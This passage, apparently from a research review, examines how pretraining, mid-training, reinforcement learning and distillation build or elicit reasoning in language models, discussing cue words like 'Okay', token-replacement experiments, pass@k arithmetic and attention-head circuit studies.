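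Replacing the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item first, eliminated the benefit. Models trained first on the queue did worse on the English questions than models with no first stage, even though the input sequences were identical and later text loss was similar. A queue's contents are the most recent additions, so a model only has to count the removals. With a stack, it has to match each removal to a particular earlier symbol. Crossing and nested brackets differ in the same way, and this difference may explain both results. Most of the benefit remained when the model wrote the stack's contents in random order, as expected if the matching matters more than the order of the output.

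The stack stage also helped most when it came before any text, and it helped less when the researchers inserted it partway through. When it came after all the text, it didn't help at any learning rate they tried, and at the highest rate the MuSiQue score fell to 23.6. The advantage of early training persisted at every checkpoint they tested through 2.7 billion tokens of text. Shinnick and colleagues take the failure of late training as a sign that the data instil abilities that ordinary models lack. The late-training result does count against the idea that stack sequences merely elicit something already in the weights. But the stack stage may not have formed the ability to answer such questions by itself, and may instead have left heads that made it easier for later text to form the circuit. The researchers did not examine how the stack stage changes the model's components.

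### From finding a token to drawing a conclusion

Most of these results concern skills that are necessary for deduction but not sufficient. A model that can find the value beside a marker can find a premise in a prompt. But deduction also requires it to check that the premise satisfies a rule, use the result in the next step, and draw no conclusion when a premise is missing. Lower perplexity is even weaker evidence of deduction, because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on an inference.

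Automaton training changed first-attempt scores on general reasoning tests only a little. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt, and from 36.6% to 37.9% when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. On BigBench-Lite, a mixture of tasks that includes syllogisms and logic puzzles, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. A model that reasons more reliably should do better on its first attempt, so the gain with four attempts looks more like the result of more varied answers. The published BigBench-Lite scores are averages over all tasks, so any effect on the syllogisms and puzzles is unknown.

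The circle task is the closest to deduction, because a model can treat each link as an implication and chain several of them without writing out the steps. But every question has an answer, and the test circles match the fine-tuning circles in size and range of steps. A harder test would remove one link from some circles and allow the answer "unknown". If the stack-trained models still named a symbol when the missing link was needed, they would have learned to follow chains quickly without learning when a chain supports a conclusion.

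## Whether later training builds reasoning or brings it out

Language models often make large gains in mathematics late in training, when developers tune them on worked reasoning traces and reward correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it use abilities it had already learned from earlier text. If the abilities were already there, anyone looking for the data behind a reasoning circuit should look mainly at pretraining and mid-training.

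### The model's own answers as training data

Reinforcement learning for mathematics needs no written solutions. The model answers each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the weights change so that correct responses become more likely. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, build on a version called MaxRL, which amounts to ordinary text prediction. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes response y to problem x, and p(x) the probability that it solves x. Then

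∇ log p(x) = average of ∇ log π(y | x) over correct responses y

The right-hand side is the gradient for predicting text, where the text is the model's own correct responses. If none of the sampled responses is correct, the problem has no effect on the weights. The model therefore learns only from text it could already write, even if rarely. This fits the second view but doesn't prove it, because each update can enable the model to solve slightly harder problems, and those solutions then become training data too.

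Much of the dispute concerns results measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes both sides. Some studies found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt but lost most of this lead when both were given 128 attempts, and concluded that the training only makes existing abilities more reliable. Other studies found that the training produced large gains on artificial tasks that the base model could hardly solve.

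Neither result is decisive, because pass@k depends on how often a model uses an ability as well as on whether it has one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, pass@128 rises to 72%. The increase could look like a new ability even if the model had only started to use a method it already had.

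### Two tokens in place of reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence for the second view comes from the fixed openings that Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave to base models. The probability of an opening c followed by a continuation y is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Reinforcement learning could make good openings more common or improve what the model writes after them. Supplying the opening removes the first effect from the comparison.

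To find an opening, the researchers took the 20 that a model was most likely to write and, with each, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems. They kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often, so they didn't need to know the right answers. For Olmo-3-7B, they chose the full stop, blank line and "Okay" already described, which ranked eighth when they later tested 500 openings. For Qwen3-14B, they chose "Alright" followed by a comma.

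The opening raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above that of its reinforcement-trained version. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87%, which matched reinforcement learning. In one problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the task is to find the total number of students. Olmo wrote 1002 without any working when its response began with "Answer", but it worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 1251, when the response began with "Okay".

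Longer responses explain only part of the gain. Opening with "Okay" raised the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice that length and lowered accuracy. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" gave higher accuracy at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

Given identical text, the base model and the reinforcement-trained model differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and mostly agreed after that. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. In another test on Olmo, one model wrote the start of the response, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other model continued it.

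| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Reinforcement-trained | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Reinforcement-trained | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Base | 77.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the opening, regardless of which model continued it. For this model and this test, reinforcement learning mainly brought out an ability that the base model already had.

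The finding applies to reinforcement learning on a base model with no other tuning in between. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through the full sequence of post-training stages, scored 96.5% in its chat format, almost 19 points above the base model with its cue, a difference that two tokens can't account for. In majority votes over equal numbers of responses, reinforcement learning still outperformed the cue in the 32-billion-weight Olmo, but not in Olmo-3-7B or Qwen3-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no cue that worked.

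### Editing the data behind the cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test whether the word's effect comes from this association, Wang and colleagues repeated part of mid-training three times from the same checkpoint, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. Each opening word in the table follows a full stop and a blank line.

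| Opening word | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

These MATH-500 scores are lower than the earlier ones because the models received only a tenth of the usual mid-training and the researchers limited responses to 7,168 tokens. When they made the "chicken" replacement across the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 76.9%.

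After the original training, a response that began with "Chicken" would turn into an invented problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem it was given. It still used "chicken" to mean the bird in ordinary sentences. In the third run, "Okay" made the model write a new question and ignore the one in the prompt.

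An instruction can get its effect in the same way. In another run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 16.5% accuracy, up from 6.4%, while "Think step by step" gave 14.9%.

### The trigger and the ability

The edits show that the training data determine which words set off reasoning. They don't show which data formed the reasoning, because the traces in all three runs were the same apart from the replaced words. In the third run, "Okay" had become useless, but the same weights solved 40% of the problems after "Chicken", so redirecting the cue had left the ability in place. When the researchers repeated the redirection with SmolLM3-3B, another open model, it solved 2.4% of the problems when "Okay" followed a blank line, but 25.0% when "Okay" followed the marker that opens a reasoning trace in that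 model's training data.

"Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model had trained on the mid-training traces, and its advantage grew during mid-training. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces but worked about as well as "Okay", so the model must have generalised across words that introduce thinking aloud, perhaps from ordinary conversations and forum posts.

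The SmolLM3 experiment also varied the amount of reasoning text. Accuracy with "Okay" was 19.3% when traces made up 0.55% of a 2-billion-token run and 25.1% when they made up 10%. The traces therefore probably improved the reasoning itself as well as supplying a trigger, although more practice with their format could have had the same effect. A run without any traces would show how much of the 19.3% depends on them.

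Llama's failure is ambiguous for the same reason. In the format used for Olmo, the grading program could find no answer in 94% of Llama's responses. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama solved 18.7% of the problems, and the cues lowered that score. Llama may have lacked the ability, or it may have had the ability but no short opening that triggered it. Chan and colleagues distrust base-model scores for similar reasons.

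### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with models whose entire training data they controlled. They trained transformers with 100 million weights on artificial word problems. A program chose a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which kept lucky guesses from counting.

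The base model trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It then trained with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but never pass@128. This agrees with the studies that found no new abilities, but pass@128 was already close to its maximum there.

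Harder problems gave a different result. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14-operation problems raised pass@128 on both groups by up to 42%. Training on problems the model had already mastered, or on problems far too hard for it, extended its range much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

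After the later training, the model can chain together more of the operations it learned in pretraining. The earlier caveat about pass@128 applies here too, since a base model that almost never solves a 15-operation problem may still solve it once in several thousand attempts. But if a model used to break down after 14 dependent steps and can now reliably carry out 20, a different opening probably would not have brought out that ability. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the longer chains could come from a new component or from fewer errors in an old one.

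Another experiment tested how much pretraining data on a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve longer problems on that subject. The pretraining data contained long problems set in one kind of story but only two-operation problems set in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length from both kinds. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve the longer problems of that kind. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

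Such a low threshold matters for experiments that remove data. If a type of text makes up 10% of a corpus but an ability needs it to make up only 1%, researchers who removed nine-tenths of that text would find that the model still had the ability, and might wrongly conclude that the text was unnecessary.

### Rewards that reach the first step

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical result that explains why the choice of problems matters so much. In the task it studies, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each and names a starting point. The network has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write any number of intermediate points, and it gets a reward only if it stops at the right end.

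The paper proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in a single step. A single layer is enough if the model writes out intermediate steps. Several procedures would earn the reward, including one that wanders back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end. The question is which of these procedures reinforcement learning finds.

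Let c be the share of training examples that start within a fixed distance s of the end. The main theorem states that if c is above zero, then after a training time of order

n² / (c ε²)

each step moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. The network thus learns the direct procedure, although nobody rewarded it for being direct.

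The second theorem covers training data without easy examples. If every example starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain's length, the network's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n. This happens because an untrained network often jumps to an unrelated point. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about the steps before the jump. If each step has a 5% chance of a jump, a direct path of 20 steps avoids one 36% of the time, but a path of 100 steps avoids one only 0.6% of the time.

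The theorems hold for a simplified network with one attention layer and no softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Training changes only the weights that determine where the network attends. It starts from weights that treat all points alike and follows the exact average gradient. The positive result also requires training data with no examples of intermediate length. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that learning succeeded without most of these conditions.

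The network must start with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward, an assumption that represents what it learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then strengthens its attention to the link that leads forward from the current point, until the network follows the chain almost without error. Whether this training builds the ability or brings it out is partly a matter of degree, because the network had the tendency at the start but could not yet do the task. The resulting component resembles the attention heads in Maltoni and Ferrara's small network, which also chained copies into a deduction.

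The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Training only on very simple problems failed.

This is compatible with the advice to train a model at the edge of its ability, because both results depend on rewards that come often enough to guide learning. Zhang and colleagues' base model had already learned the easy problems in pretraining, so it earned rewards on slightly harder ones, whereas Qwen needed the easy problems to start earning rewards.

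### Reasoning data early or late

If reinforcement learning depends on what earlier data have taught, it may matter when a model is first given worked reasoning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained 8-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens each. One model's data contained only general text, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

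The models with early reasoning data were ahead after pretraining and stayed ahead, finishing with a 19% lead on expert-level tests. The model without early reasoning data did not catch up even with more intensive fine-tuning. Every model learned the question-and-answer format in fine-tuning, so familiarity with that format is unlikely to explain the lead that remained afterwards. The early data seem to have formed something that later training could build on.

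However, the catch-up test did not compare equal amounts of data. The early reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, so a single pass could contain no more than about 157 billion tokens and probably contained far fewer. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not replace a large amount of early reasoning data, but not that the same amount would help less if it came later.

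Akter and colleagues also compared two kinds of reasoning data: a broad collection of 336 billion tokens with uneven quality, and 1.2 million carefully selected examples with long reasoning traces, mostly in mathematics. The broad data helped more in pretraining, by 11% on average, while the selected data helped more in fine-tuning, by 15%. Even if each selected example had 32,000 tokens, the set would have to repeat at least five times to fill a fifth of the pretraining run, whereas the broad collection would not repeat at all. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity in pretraining may therefore come from the lack of repetition.

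Adding large amounts of mixed-quality examples during fine-tuning lowered mathematics scores by 5% on average. In pretraining, adding the selected examples to the broad collection made almost no difference to the base model's scores, but after fine-tuning, the model trained on both scored 4% higher than the one trained on the broad collection alone.

Zhang and colleagues also studied mid-training, by dividing a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and ordinary training on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning worked best for single attempts at problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, less mid-training followed by heavy reinforcement learning worked better, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

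Song and colleagues went further and removed the boundaries between training stages. They trained models with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of solved logic-style puzzles. In the usual sequence, the puzzles came after the text and before reinforcement learning. The researchers compared this with mixing the puzzles into the last part of pretraining and again into reinforcement learning, which introduced new combinations of the reasoning steps.

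The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best run with separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before reinforcement learning, however, the staged model had solved more puzzles of the sizes used in training than any mixed model. Mixing also preserved the models' ability to predict ordinary text. For intermediate amounts of computation, though, separate stages gave higher accuracy. The researchers also tried more mixed configurations than staged ones, which gave mixing more chances to produce the highest score.

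The advantage was also smaller with realistic data. Song and colleagues trained a model with 760 million weights on mathematics problems, mixing in up to 5% web text, code, mathematics and reasoning traces. As that share grew, accuracy in mathematics hardly changed or fell slightly. The main benefit was that the model forgot less. Timing therefore seems to matter most when the early data contain examples of the operations that reinforcement learning later combines.

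### Steering a base model like a reasoning model

Studies of model internals suggest that the answer depends on the kind of post-training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the difference between nine base models and their reasoning versions. Four of the reasoning versions were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation (fine-tuning on traces written by a stronger model), and one with both.

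The method has three steps:

1. Sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types by the activity inside the model. Examples of such types are checking a result and setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, find a vector that makes the base model continue more like the reasoning model when added to its activations.
3. Let the base model write the response, with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two would choose different tokens, use the reasoning model's activity to pick a type and add the matching vector to the base model.

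The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Recovery is the share of the gap between the base model's score and the reasoning model's score that the hybrid closes. If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, recovery is 30/40, or 75%. Average recovery was about 76% for models trained with reinforcement learning, with vectors added at only 5–12% of tokens, and 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

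The first conclusion agrees with the cue experiments, although here the reasoning model guides the whole response. The second is less secure because low recovery shows only that a few vectors can't reproduce what distillation changed. The change could still consist of many small adjustments to existing mechanisms. Recovery was also close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and 15–20% for the two largest, so larger base models may already contain more of what distillation seems to add.

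Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, identified a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to a distilled version of the model caused backtracking, meaning that the model abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction therefore existed before distillation but caused backtracking only afterwards. In this example, an existing representation became part of a new circuit, so a search for the training data behind that circuit would have to cover both the base model's training and the distillation.

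### New heads or heads that write a new opening

*Thinking Sparks!* traces circuits in Qwen models before and after post-training and counts an attention head as new if it belongs only to the later circuit. After distillation, about two-thirds of the original heads and all of the original MLP layers were still active, alongside many new heads. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave a similar result, with about half of the new heads in place after 100 steps. Reinforcement learning added few heads, and many of them dropped out as the reward rose and fell. It added many more in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, perhaps because that model was initially weaker at mathematics.

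Disabling the new heads had mixed effects. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, it lowered accuracy on AMC, a school mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Disabling heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-weight version, disabling the new heads lowered the AMC score from 81.9% to 78.3% but raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, or four more problems out of 30. Disabling about ten of the heads that appeared during fine-tuning brought many scores close to zero. But the 1.5-billion-weight distilled model also scored zero when the researchers disabled heads involved in recalling trivia, so a score near zero doesn't show that the disabled heads are part of a reasoning circuit.

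A more basic problem is that some of the heads *Thinking Sparks!* identifies may only help the model begin in one style or the other. The paper finds the circuits by contrasting typical openings of the two models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model and "To determine the" for the base model. The cue experiments show that a different opening can greatly change a model's accuracy even when its weights stay the same, so some of the new heads may trigger reasoning rather than carry it out.

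Giving both models the same opening would help tell these possibilities apart. If the supposedly new heads also became active in the base model once its response began with "Okay", post-training would not have created them. The researchers would also need prompts that differ in a premise or a rule, like those Nguyen and colleagues used, because comparing two openings cannot show which heads combine statements into a conclusion.
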